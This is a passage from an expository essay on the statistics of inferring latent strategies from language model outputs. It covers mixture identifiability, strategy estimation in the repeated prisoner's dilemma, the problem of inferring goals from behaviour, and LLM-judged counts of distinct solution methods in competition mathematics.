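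That is the worst case, and groups can be much smaller when responses are richer. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) shows that three responses per group are enough for any number of strategies, provided that no strategy's response distribution is a weighted combination of the others (the weights may be negative). Yes-or-no answers can't meet this condition with more than two strategies, because any yes-rate is a weighted combination of any two others. Two responses per group are enough if each strategy sometimes produces a response that none of the others ever does. Final answers to the 391 question include no such responses, since both strategies end in "no". Traces might, if only the difference of squares ever leads a model to write "400 − 9". This is a good mathematical reason to look at traces and not just final answers.

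Asking different questions under the same pick also helps. The answers to *L* different yes-or-no questions form 2^*L* patterns, which carry more information than a count of yeses on one repeated question. Allman and colleagues show that such mixtures are usually identifiable from relatively few questions, as long as the answers are independent once the strategy is fixed. Here "usually" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible mixtures, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. In *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) show that 2⌈log_*M* *K*⌉ + 1 questions with *M* options each are enough for *K* strategies, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten strategies and yes-or-no questions, that is nine questions.

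Tahmasebi and colleagues also worked out how many questions are enough to rule out every exception. If the strategies all differ in how often they give each option on a question, 2*K* − 1 such questions are always enough, and fewer may not be. If they all differ on at least one option, 2*K* questions are enough. For ten strategies, the guarantee therefore requires 19 or 20 questions instead of nine.

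Different mixtures can give the same answers even when there are fewer unknowns than free probabilities. Allman and colleagues cite an old example with three strategies and four yes-or-no questions. The mixture has 14 unknowns and the answer patterns have 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many mixtures give the same probabilities.

### Where language models break the rules

Someone who wants to apply these results to a language model has to know how many strategies it has, or at least set an upper limit. Allman and colleagues assume throughout that the number is known, and call the assumption crucial to their method. Without it, even three answers per pick can't distinguish the two-strategy model with rates of 0.3 and 0.7 from a model with one indifferent strategy and two rare, extreme ones. This second model answers yes half the time on three quarters of its picks, 10% of the time on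 an eighth, and 90% of the time on the remaining eighth. In both models, the probabilities that one, two or three answers are all yes are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185.

A fourth answer separates the two mixtures, because the probability of four yeses is 0.1241 under the original and 0.1289 under the rival. This agrees with Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), who show that a mixture of *K* components needs 2*K* responses per group, one more than before, to rule out every other mixture of any size. But no fixed number of answers is enough for every number of strategies, and the differences to be measured can be tiny, as they are in this example.

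It is also hard to get several answers under one pick of strategy. The obvious way is to ask for them in the same conversation, but then they are not independent, because the model generates the second after reading the first. Johnson and colleagues use this dependence in their method, which measures how much a model's second answer copies from the first. But the same dependence is a serious obstacle to identifying strategies. Suppose model A answers yes with probability 0.6 and then repeats its first answer to stay consistent. It now gives two yeses with probability 0.6, exactly like B, and longer series of answers match as well. The answers therefore don't show whether a model picked a strategy in advance or is repeating what it already wrote.

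Researchers can avoid this influence by restarting a model from the same partial trace and sampling separate continuations. These are independent because the network computes its probabilities only from the text so far, apart from small numerical differences. But for the same reason, the continuations share only what that text has settled. If the trace has reached "391 is close to 400", they probably share a strategy, and a reader could have guessed which one. If the text has not yet fixed a strategy, the model picks one anew in each continuation.

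Strategies also don't have a fixed mathematical form, and assuming that they do can give badly wrong results. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models on whether responses to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each of 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts. The unobserved variable was whether the response was correct, and the binomial assumption was that a model accepts all correct responses at one rate and all incorrect ones at another. Ten verdicts are far more than the three that are needed in theory with two components.

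The assumption failed in every setting. A model accepted some incorrect responses nearly every time and others almost never, so its ten verdicts on a response mostly agreed. For the 150 responses from a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Because this agreement counted as evidence of accuracy in the binomial mixture, the mixture underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the value computed from human labels. The verdicts came from separate runs, so they had not influenced each other, and the errors came from the assumed binomial form.

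Zhang and Martinez fitted the data much better by letting the acceptance rate vary from response to response, but the amount of variation is another unknown to estimate. Three verdicts per response are then too few to identify the mixture, and even four can be too few. In their example, half the responses are correct, and the judge accepts 15% of the incorrect ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. Sets of four verdicts would look exactly the same if only 25% of the responses were correct and the judge accepted 38% of the incorrect ones and rejected 5% of the correct ones, with more variation between responses. Five verdicts identify the mixture in almost every case, but in simulations with very strong agreement between verdicts, the estimates were still far off even with twenty.

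If the rates can vary and the number of strategies is also open, no number of answers is enough to identify the strategies. Suppose a model has one strategy, whose yes-rate varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. Someone could also describe this model as having two equally common strategies, one with mostly high rates (2/3 on average) and one with mostly low rates (1/3 on average). At a rate *t*, the densities of the two are 2*t* and 2(1 − *t*), which always average to 1, the density of the single strategy. Both descriptions therefore give every possible set of answers the same probability. *On the identifiability of Dirichlet mixture models* (2026) proves that any Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe rates that vary, is also a mixture of several others. The data therefore can't determine how many strategies there are.

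### Putting an assumption in place of grouped answers

An assumed form can also make up for having only one answer per pick. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items at a time, such as which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times. Their choices were often circular. For example, GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

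A mixture can produce such circles even if each of its parts is consistent. If a model ranks three items A, B, C on a third of its runs, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures in which each ordering *k* gives every item *i* a score θ, and item *i* beats item *j* with probability

σ(θ*ᵢₖ* − θ*ⱼₖ*), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

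They also allowed for some purely random choices. The same few orderings have to account for all 1,225 pairs, so together the pairs constrain the mixture in a way that one pair can't.

Chawla and colleagues' test against a single ordering with random noise is strong evidence of something more structured, and the result held up when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. The evidence for any particular number of orderings is weaker. An equal mixture of one ordering and its exact reverse gives 50% on every pair, whatever the ordering, because σ(*d*) + σ(−*d*) = 1. Exact cancellation must be rare, but it shows that the model's assumed form does not guarantee a unique solution. They warn that their model may be unidentifiable. When they tested it on artificial data, it recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

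Some of their results are outside that range. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the sacrifice question, the effective number of orderings was 4.89, which requires at least five orderings. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 on the question of which of two US cities has more people, where five competing points of view seem unlikely. Chawla and colleagues also name two other sources of circular choices, comparing items on several dimensions at once and noise that is correlated between items, but do not test them against the mixture. They say that the models behave "as if" they had several orderings, which is as much as the data support.

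### An audit of what a test can distinguish

What a test can identify depends on which answers it collects, so it makes sense to check the test before running it. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The check starts with a list of possible behaviours, or *policies*, and a property that some of them have and others lack. The test can identify the property if and only if every pair of policies that differ in it would respond differently to at least one question. Otherwise, more answers to the same questions can't help, and the test needs different questions.

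They applied this to logic puzzles whose answers were true, false or unknown. Each puzzle had an original version, a version with an edit that changed the correct answer, and a version with an edit that did not. The property was whether a model gets the original right, changes its answer when the correct answer changes, and keeps it otherwise. One of the seven policies on their list always does all three. Another keeps its original answer after any edit, a third changes its answer after every edit, and the others rely on shortcuts or fail in one response format.

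On the original puzzles alone, all seven policies gave the same answers, so they formed a single *equivalence class*, a group of policies that the test can't tell apart. Adding the edited versions split them into three classes. Using two ways of recording the answer raised the number of classes to five, and using all six ways of matching the answers to the letters A, B and C raised it to seven. The complete test had 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 combinations, but two well-chosen ones were enough to tell the ideal policy from the other six, because that doesn't require telling the six from each other.

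The results depend on the list, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and a real model may do something that isn't on it. But the distinction matters in practice. When they tested two small open models on a balanced set of puzzles, the models answered 62.0% of the original versions correctly, but got the original right and responded properly to both edits only 32.4% of the time.

The audit also included a mixture of the ideal policy and the one that never changes its answer. The full test distinguished this mixture from all seven pure policies, but recovered it only up to its equivalence class, without the exact mixing proportions. Luo and colleagues call this a genuine limit, since no method can separate two mixtures that give the same responses throughout the test. How severe the limit is depends on what someone already knows. If they know the mixture can contain only those two policies, they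 can estimate its proportions from enough repeated runs, because the ideal policy's share is the share of runs in which the answer changes when it should. But those runs can't show whether there were two policies at all. A single policy that tosses a weighted coin whenever an edit should change the answer would give the same frequencies, just as model A does for model B.

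## When can choices alone reveal a strategy?

The audit by Luo and colleagues suggests that strategies can be revealed by listing the candidate strategies in advance, then choosing situations in which they lead to different choices. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard setting for this in game theory. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points within a round, but the partner can punish it in later rounds. A strategy in this game is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history so far.

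### What one defection can show

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) defines several strategies that people often use. One is to always cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two highest payoffs (30 or 37 here) and otherwise switches.

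Against a partner who always cooperates, all four cooperate in every round, and a thousand rounds would not tell them apart. But suppose the partner defects in rounds 3 and 5 (C is cooperation and D is defection):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | D |
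| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | C |

The partner's first defection separates "always cooperate" from the other strategies in round 4. The partner's return to cooperation then separates tit-for-tat, which cooperates again in round 5. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift both keep defecting, the latter because defecting against a cooperator earned it 37 points. Only a second defection by the partner separates these two.

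*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 kept defecting after another player had defected only once. This rules out tit-for-tat. It fits grim trigger, but it also fits win-stay lose-shift, which would keep defecting as long as the partner kept cooperating.

### Estimating the shares of strategies

Real players make mistakes, so their moves rarely match a rule exactly. The *strategy frequency estimation method*, which economists introduced in 2011, allows for these mistakes. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied it to the choices of 234 people. Most of them played against GPT-5.2, and the rest played against each other. Each person played seven games with the payoffs above, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round.

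The method starts from a fixed list of candidates. Anwar and Georgalos chose six: the four in the table, "always defect", and a strategy called T2 that punishes a defection for two rounds. It then assumes that each person picks one candidate and follows it in every round, except that with probability γ they make the opposite move by mistake. If a person's moves agree with candidate *k* in *a* rounds and disagree in *d* rounds, their likelihood under that candidate is

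P(moves | *k*) = (1 − γ)^*a* · γ^*d*

Suppose someone facing the partner in the table plays C, C, C, D, C, D. Tit-for-tat agrees with every move, grim trigger disagrees in round 5, and "always cooperate" disagrees in rounds 4 and 6. With γ = 0.1, the likelihoods are

tit-for-tat: 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531

grim trigger: 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.059

always cooperate: 0.9⁴ × 0.1² ≈ 0.007

Each disagreement makes a candidate nine times less likely. Finally, a program searches for the error rate and the shares π that make everyone's moves together most likely, by maximising

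Σ over people of ln( Σ over *k* of π*ₖ* · P(moves | *k*) )

This is a mixture, but the list specifies in advance how each strategy plays. With six candidates, the only unknowns are five free shares and one error rate.

The table below shows the estimates for the human players, in per cent. The last row gives the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same game.

| | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, chat before each game | AI partner, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
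|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Always cooperate | 5.6 | 13.7 | 40.1 | 14.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Grim trigger | 40.0 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 4.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| T2 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Informative rounds | 46.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 28.5 |

It is fairly clear that chat nearly eliminated "always defect", since that strategy differs from the others from the first round. The evidence is weaker for Anwar and Georgalos's other conclusion, that people who can chat every round reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The five other candidate strategies all prescribe cooperation until someone defects, so only the rounds after a defection can distinguish them. With an AI partner and constant chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. The fall in tit-for-tat from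 39.5% to zero is statistically strong (*p* = 0.001), but the rise in "always cooperate" is less certain (*p* = 0.062). Anwar and Georgalos advise reading the shares as descriptions of play that is consistent with a strategy, not as proof of what people would do after a defection.

The estimates for GPT-5.2 show the difficulty better. Tit-for-tat had a share of 90.3% without chat, 47.3% with chat before each game and 64.2% with chat every round. Grim trigger's shares in the same conditions were 7.5%, 42.9% and zero. Yet in all three conditions, the model opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more. It almost never defected first without chat, and seldom did with chat. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes to the people it played against. This is plausible, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only when a partner defects and then cooperates again, which rarely happens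 if partners seldom defect.

If models play against opponents programmed with fixed strategies, differences between the models can't come from opponents adapting to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses this method, which Fontana and colleagues had already used with three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Their opponents cooperated at random with a set probability for 100 rounds, so they usually switched between cooperating and defecting many times in a game. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the opponent defected in less than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

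Fontana and colleagues also applied strategy frequency estimation to the models' moves, but they scored each strategy separately from 0 to 1, and the scores need not add up to 1. The scores therefore measure how closely a model's play resembles each strategy, not how often the model uses it. The researchers first checked that the models could answer questions about the game's rules and history, which most did with 80% to 100% accuracy. Without such a check, a model that misread the history could be mistaken for one with an unusual strategy.

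### Strategies that are not on the list

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated artificial games by players who followed "always cooperate", "always defect", tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, some with a 5% error rate. A small neural network trained on these games classified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time when players made errors. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games played by language models, and kept only those in which it assigned each player a single strategy with a probability above 0.9.

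In these games, win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common labels were "always cooperate" (31.7%) and win-stay lose-shift (29.6%), while Mistral Large's were spread fairly evenly over all four strategies. These percentages are not quite shares of games, because Huynh and colleagues counted every strategy that fitted the moves. A game in which both players always cooperated would count toward three strategies. The paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.5%.

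A more basic weakness of the cut-off is that a player can follow a strategy outside the list and still get a confident label. Huynh and colleagues set aside the less certain games as possible signs of unlisted strategies, but this would not catch every such player. Grim trigger, for example, is not one of the four listed strategies. If the partner defects once, in round 3 of a ten-round game, a grim trigger player cooperates three times and then defects seven times, exactly as win-stay lose-shift would. The next best candidate, "always defect", is wrong in three rounds. With a 5% error rate, each wrong round makes a candidate 19 times less likely, so win-stay lose-shift is 19³ = 6,859 times as likely as "always defect". The player easily passes the 0.9 cut-off and is mislabelled. Some of the models labelled as win-stay lose-shift could therefore have been playing something like grim trigger,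 as GPT-4 may have done in Akata and colleagues' study.

A follow-up by an overlapping group shows that a closed list of strategies can hide how much play fits none of them. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five newer models each play ten-round games against copies of themselves, 10,000 games in all. They first checked whether a player's moves exactly matched any of the same four rules, and used a neural network only when this check didn't settle the label. Most games matched no rule cleanly, but the network still had to choose one of the four. As a result, 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay lose-shift labels went to play that none of the rules matched.

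Occasional mistakes don't explain all of the departures from the listed rules. A player who followed one of the rules with a 5% error rate would break it in an average of 0.5 rounds per game. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from the nearest rule in 1.7 rounds when the penalties in the game were smallest and 2.0 when they were largest, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 2.0 and 2.2. Some other models matched the listed rules more closely. Qwen3 235B departed from the nearest one in only 0.3 rounds at the smallest penalties. The models' moves also generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, whereas tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's. Han and colleagues therefore say only that a game resembles a strategy.

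In their main experiment, they multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not the game. None of the four rules depends on the size of the penalties, but Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27.4% of rounds at one scale and 91.0% at another. A label based on its games at one scale would therefore have been a poor guide to its play at others.

A longer list of candidates would leave out fewer strategies, but it needs more informative rounds. Anwar and Georgalos used six candidates rather than the 24 in an earlier study, partly because their games were too short to distinguish that many.

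### Separating the evidence from its use

Choices can reveal more when a task has separate stages. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game with four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. A player tests one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to say which button is the biased one. In each testing round, up to three buttons are unavailable. Blocking a player's favourite button serves the same purpose as the partner's defection, because the next choice shows whether the player is following the evidence or repeating themselves.

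The best possible player is right 67.8% of the time. To find out where a real player falls short, the researchers took the evidence that the player had gathered and calculated how often an ideal final choice would have been right. This splits the shortfall in two:

sampling loss = best possible success − success with the player's evidence and an ideal final choice

inference loss = success with the player's evidence and an ideal final choice − actual success

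For people, the sampling loss was 1.5 percentage points and the inference loss was 5.8. For models with extended reasoning, the averages were 5.1 and 2.9. Subtracting both losses from 67.8% leaves each group with an accuracy of about 60%, so accuracy alone would not show that people were better at choosing what to test and the models were better at using the results.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of behaviour with a few latent variables. In the final choice, the probability of naming button *k* is proportional to

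ω*ₖ* · exp(κ · *h*ₖ)

Here *h*ₖ is the remembered evidence for the button, ω*ₖ* is a preference for it regardless of evidence, and κ measures how decisively the player uses the evidence. Memory is described by β. If β is positive, evidence from *n* rounds ago counts only exp(−β*n*) as much as the latest evidence, and if it is negative, the earliest evidence counts most. With β = 0, κ = 1 and no preferences, a player who is 60% confident in a button names it 60% of the time. If κ is very large instead, the player always names the most probable button. Other variables describe the testing rounds, including a tendency to repeat the last button.

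Extended reasoning generally moved models towards accurate memory (β near 0) and raised κ. κ alone accounted for 63% of the differences between models in inference loss. Extended reasoning improved the choice of what to test much less. The fitted model predicted new choices better than a simple count of each player's past choices for all 38 combinations of player and condition. The fitting procedure also recovered the known parameter values of simulated players.

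However, a player's final choices can't reveal β when κ is 0, because the evidence then drops out of the formula and the choices are the same whatever β is. Guiomar and colleagues therefore warn that β is weakly identifiable for players who choose almost at random. Recovering values from simulated players also assumes that real players have these variables, so it doesn't rule out a different model that fits equally well.

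### Why a known strategy doesn't reveal a goal

In the button game, the researchers set the goal and could calculate the ideal play, so they knew what counted as a mistake. Outside such games, we have to infer both what a player wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone can't settle these questions, even if we know what the player would do in every possible situation. The paper is about how an AI could learn what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent.

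A *policy*, π, is the complete rule for acting. A *reward function*, *R*, represents the goal by giving a number to every action in every situation, and a *planner*, *p*, turns a goal into a policy. A planner and a goal are compatible with the observed behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Whatever the policy is, any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores the goal and always outputs π, so the policy alone can't rule out any goal.

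A player whose every move matches grim trigger could, for example, have any of these pairs:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Score points | Plans ahead and sees that a threat keeps partners cooperating |
| None | Plays grim trigger whatever the goal |
| Make the moves that grim trigger prescribes | Takes the action that serves the goal best at each step |
| Avoid the moves that grim trigger prescribes | Takes the action that serves the goal worst at each step |
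| Lose points | Plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of its goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair is the negative of the first. If −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The obvious response is that the odd pairs are contrived, and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the goal. From the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of the degenerate pairs. So, writing *K* for the length of the shortest program,

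*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(simplest compatible pair) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. A preference for simplicity therefore can't be relied on to reject the degenerate pairs. It can't reject the negative pair either, since a program can add two minus signs to the true pair at almost no cost.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A human's true pair would have to specify every bias exactly, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

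This last step is the most open to objection. The true pair may be complex, but so is human behaviour, and perhaps the shortest program for the behaviour works by computing what the person wants and how they plan. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it. The proofs don't exclude this. The best answer is that the true pair also determines which actions are mistakes, and the policy alone does not. Unless a short program can derive the mistakes from the policy, the true pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence, though far from conclusive, that there isn't one.

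The argument need not conflict with physics, where a preference for simplicity works well even though laws that list every event could also "explain" the history of the universe. Physicists mainly need to predict what happens, including in experiments they have not run. The equivalent here is predicting what a player will do, and the policy already does that. Dividing the policy into a planner and a goal is an extra step, which matters to someone who wants to help the player get what they want or to judge whether an AI's goals are safe.

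Asking the player helps less than one might expect, because the answer is also behaviour. If someone says they wish they exercised more, we need to assume something about their honesty and self-knowledge before we can treat the statement as evidence of a goal.

The negative pair is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the unproved step. Even a small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which of the two programs is shorter may depend on the programming language, so length is an unreliable way to decide whether a player wants to win or to lose.

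Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that inferring goals may still be possible. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and a machine could be given similar ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity about the goal remains under several common assumptions about how agents choose, and how far each assumption can be wrong before the inference fails. It describes removing both problems entirely as unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

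Even the mild assumption that language models act sensibly on what they have worked out can be wrong. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the activations of three open models during games. These readings were usually more accurate than what the models stated when asked. Choosing the best action given the readings would have earned more than the models' actual choices in about 95% of games. The models also favoured actions labelled with certain letters, regardless of the payoffs. Anyone who assumed the models were acting sensibly on what they had worked out would often have inferred the wrong beliefs or the wrong goal.

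## What do repeated samples show about the range of strategies?

When a response includes its working, it shows the method as well as the answer. Someone who asks a model the 391 question a hundred times can then sort the responses by method and count them, which one-word answers don't allow. In 2026 several groups of researchers did this for competition mathematics, using language models to sort the responses. Their counts depend on how many samples they drew, what the judge counted as a different method, and what the prompt asked for.

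### Sorting responses by method

In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new form of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) widens a model's range of strategies. They sampled 32 responses to each of 123 competition problems from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and from each of six trained versions of it. One LLM judge described the method of each response in a sentence or two, leaving out arithmetic, notation, checks and writing style. A second judge received the problem and all the descriptions in shuffled order, without being told which model had produced each one or whether its answer was right. It grouped the descriptions that shared a core idea, and each group counted as one strategy.

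If a response included several approaches, the first judge described only the one that led to the final answer. For example, a response to the 391 question that tries dividing by 7 without success and then factors a difference of squares would count once, as a difference of squares.

Lee and colleagues had their judge read whole solutions instead of summaries. The judge sorted the solutions into groups in batches of up to eight, then compared one representative from each group to merge groups across batches. This avoids comparing 64 long solutions at once, but a solution put in the wrong group within its batch stays with that group when groups are merged.

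### How many samples are enough?

If a model uses a strategy with probability *p* on each run, the probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a strategy used 5% of the time and 32 samples,

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

So 32 samples miss this strategy about one time in five. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a model had ten such strategies, 32 samples would miss about two of them on average. Even with a perfect judge, the number of groups therefore tends to be lower than the number of strategies.

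The chance of seeing a rare strategy is even lower if only correct responses count, as in most of these studies. If a model uses a strategy 5% of the time and gets the right answer with it half the time, only 2.5% of samples are correct solutions that use it, and it takes 119 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Because the count grows with the number of samples, a fair comparison between models needs the same number from each. Yeo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both calculate an *expected coverage*, the average number of strategies in a random subset of the responses. If there are *M* correct responses, with *n*ᵢ of them in group *i*, the expected coverage of *k* draws is

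coverage(*k*) = Σᵢ [1 − C(*M* − *n*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that none of the *k* draws comes from group *i*. Suppose 32 correct responses split into groups of 24, 6 and 2. There are 35,960 ways to choose four of them, and the groups contribute

group of 24: 1 − 70 / 35,960 ≈ 0.998

group of 6: 1 − 14,950 / 35,960 ≈ 0.584

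group of 2: 1 − 27,405 / 35,960 ≈ 0.238

Four draws therefore show about 1.8 strategies on average. More draws show more:

| Draws | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected strategies | 1.00 | 1.82 | 2.30 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

The formula only averages over strategies the judge has already found, so it can't reveal a fourth strategy that none of the 32 responses used.

Yeo and colleagues' main measure is coverage divided by the number of strategies that all the versions together found for the problem. With 32 samples, their training method reached 62.2%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO, a standard method. A version that solves more problems scores higher on this measure even if it solves each of them in only one way, so they also compared the versions on the 27 problems for which every version produced 32 correct responses within 256 attempts. On these problems, the original model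 used an average of 1.86 strategies per problem, the GRPO version 1.74, and the version trained with their method 2.42. By this judge's count, their method did increase the range of strategies, but the gain over the original model was only about half a strategy per problem.

A different measure, which Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBalance*, use, is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different strategies. If *p*ₖ is the share of correct responses in group *k*, this is

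D = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²

For the split of 24, 6 and 2, D is about 0.40. On a set of 2024 competition problems, Huang and colleagues found average D values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.22 for models trained in three ways. A model with two strategies would have a D of about 0.10 if it used one of them 95% of the time. Rare strategies barely affect D, so estimating D takes fewer samples than estimating the number of strategies, but D reveals little about those rare strategies. Huang and colleagues describe their comparison as a diagnostic because it rests on one random seed and an LLM judge.

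### Different words, same method

Researchers often measure how much the texts differ, which is simpler and cheaper than asking a judge. Lee and colleagues tested whether such measures detect differences in approach. One measure counts the pairs of adjacent words that two solutions share. Another converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists.

Both measures have trouble with how mathematical solutions are written. Solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions and set up the same quantities, even when their approaches differ. In the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61.2% of all correct solutions to that problem. On problems with more overlap than this, both measures were much worse at separating approaches. Small rewordings, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, were also enough to make solutions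 with the same approach look further apart on both measures than solutions with different approaches.

Two responses to a problem that Huang and colleagues discuss show a real difference in approach. The problem concerns a tetrahedron with two edges each of length √41, √80 and √89. One response calculated the volume from the edge lengths with a standard determinant. The other used the fact that 41 = 4² + 5², 80 = 4² + 8² and 89 = 5² + 8² to fit the tetrahedron into a 4 by 5 by 8 box, then calculated the volume from the coordinates of the corners. Both responses contain the same given numbers, volume and final answer.

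Lee and colleagues then tested five measures on pairs of four-solution sets, where one set contained one more approach than the other. All five usually gave the more varied set the higher score when comparing one approach with two, but they did much worse with two against three or three against four. On single pairs of solutions, the measure based on meaning was the weakest for all three models tested. A more elaborate measure, in which a language model first breaks each solution into steps, did no better than counting shared word pairs. Text measures can therefore help someone notice that a model has more than one approach, but not count how many it has.

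Training a model to vary its text shows where this leads. The average textual difference between two responses combines two kinds of pairs:

text diversity = α · (difference within an approach) + (1 − α) · (difference between approaches)

Here α is the share of pairs that use the same approach. Suppose α is 0.5, and the average text difference is 0.6 for pairs with the same approach and 0.7 for pairs with different approaches. Text diversity is then 0.65. If α and the same-approach difference both rise to 0.8 while the different-approach difference stays at 0.7, text diversity rises to 0.78, even though the model varies its approach less. Something like this happened when Lee and colleagues trained models with an extra reward for varied text. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in text diversity came from pairs with the same approach. The expected number of approaches in 16 correct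 responses from Qwen2.5-3B fell from 2.30 before training to 1.52 after.

### Where one method ends and another begins

The number of strategies also depends on how finely the judge divides them. One problem in *Beyond Accuracy* asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and ignore the last, which gives 9! / (2! · 3! · 4!) = 1,260. Another is to add up three cases according to the colour of the cube left out: 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. GPT-5.4 instead started from all 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings of eight cubes and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. *Beyond Accuracy* counts this as the case-by-case strategy, because it treats subtraction as another way of handling the cases. A judge that made finer distinctions would report three strategies instead of two.

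Studies differ in how finely they tell judges to separate solutions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, told theirs to separate solutions only if the overall strategies were "completely distinct". Lee and colleagues found in early trials that a judge with simple instructions made too many groups, treating a change of notation or an added check as a new approach. In their final instructions, they listed differences to ignore and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt.

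The difficulty of telling strategies apart also varies with the subject. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether two solutions used the same approach for 91% of pairs in algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, since half of the pairs were chosen to match and half to differ. A count of strategies in geometry is therefore much less certain than one in algebra.

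To check their own judge, Yeo and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, group the same descriptions. They compared the results using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is based on pairs of responses:

index = (both − chance) / (average − chance)

"Both" is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same group, and "average" is the mean of the number of pairs each judge grouped together. "Chance" is the value of "both" expected if the groups had the same sizes but random members. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The mean score across problems was 0.72, which Yeo and colleagues call substantial agreement.

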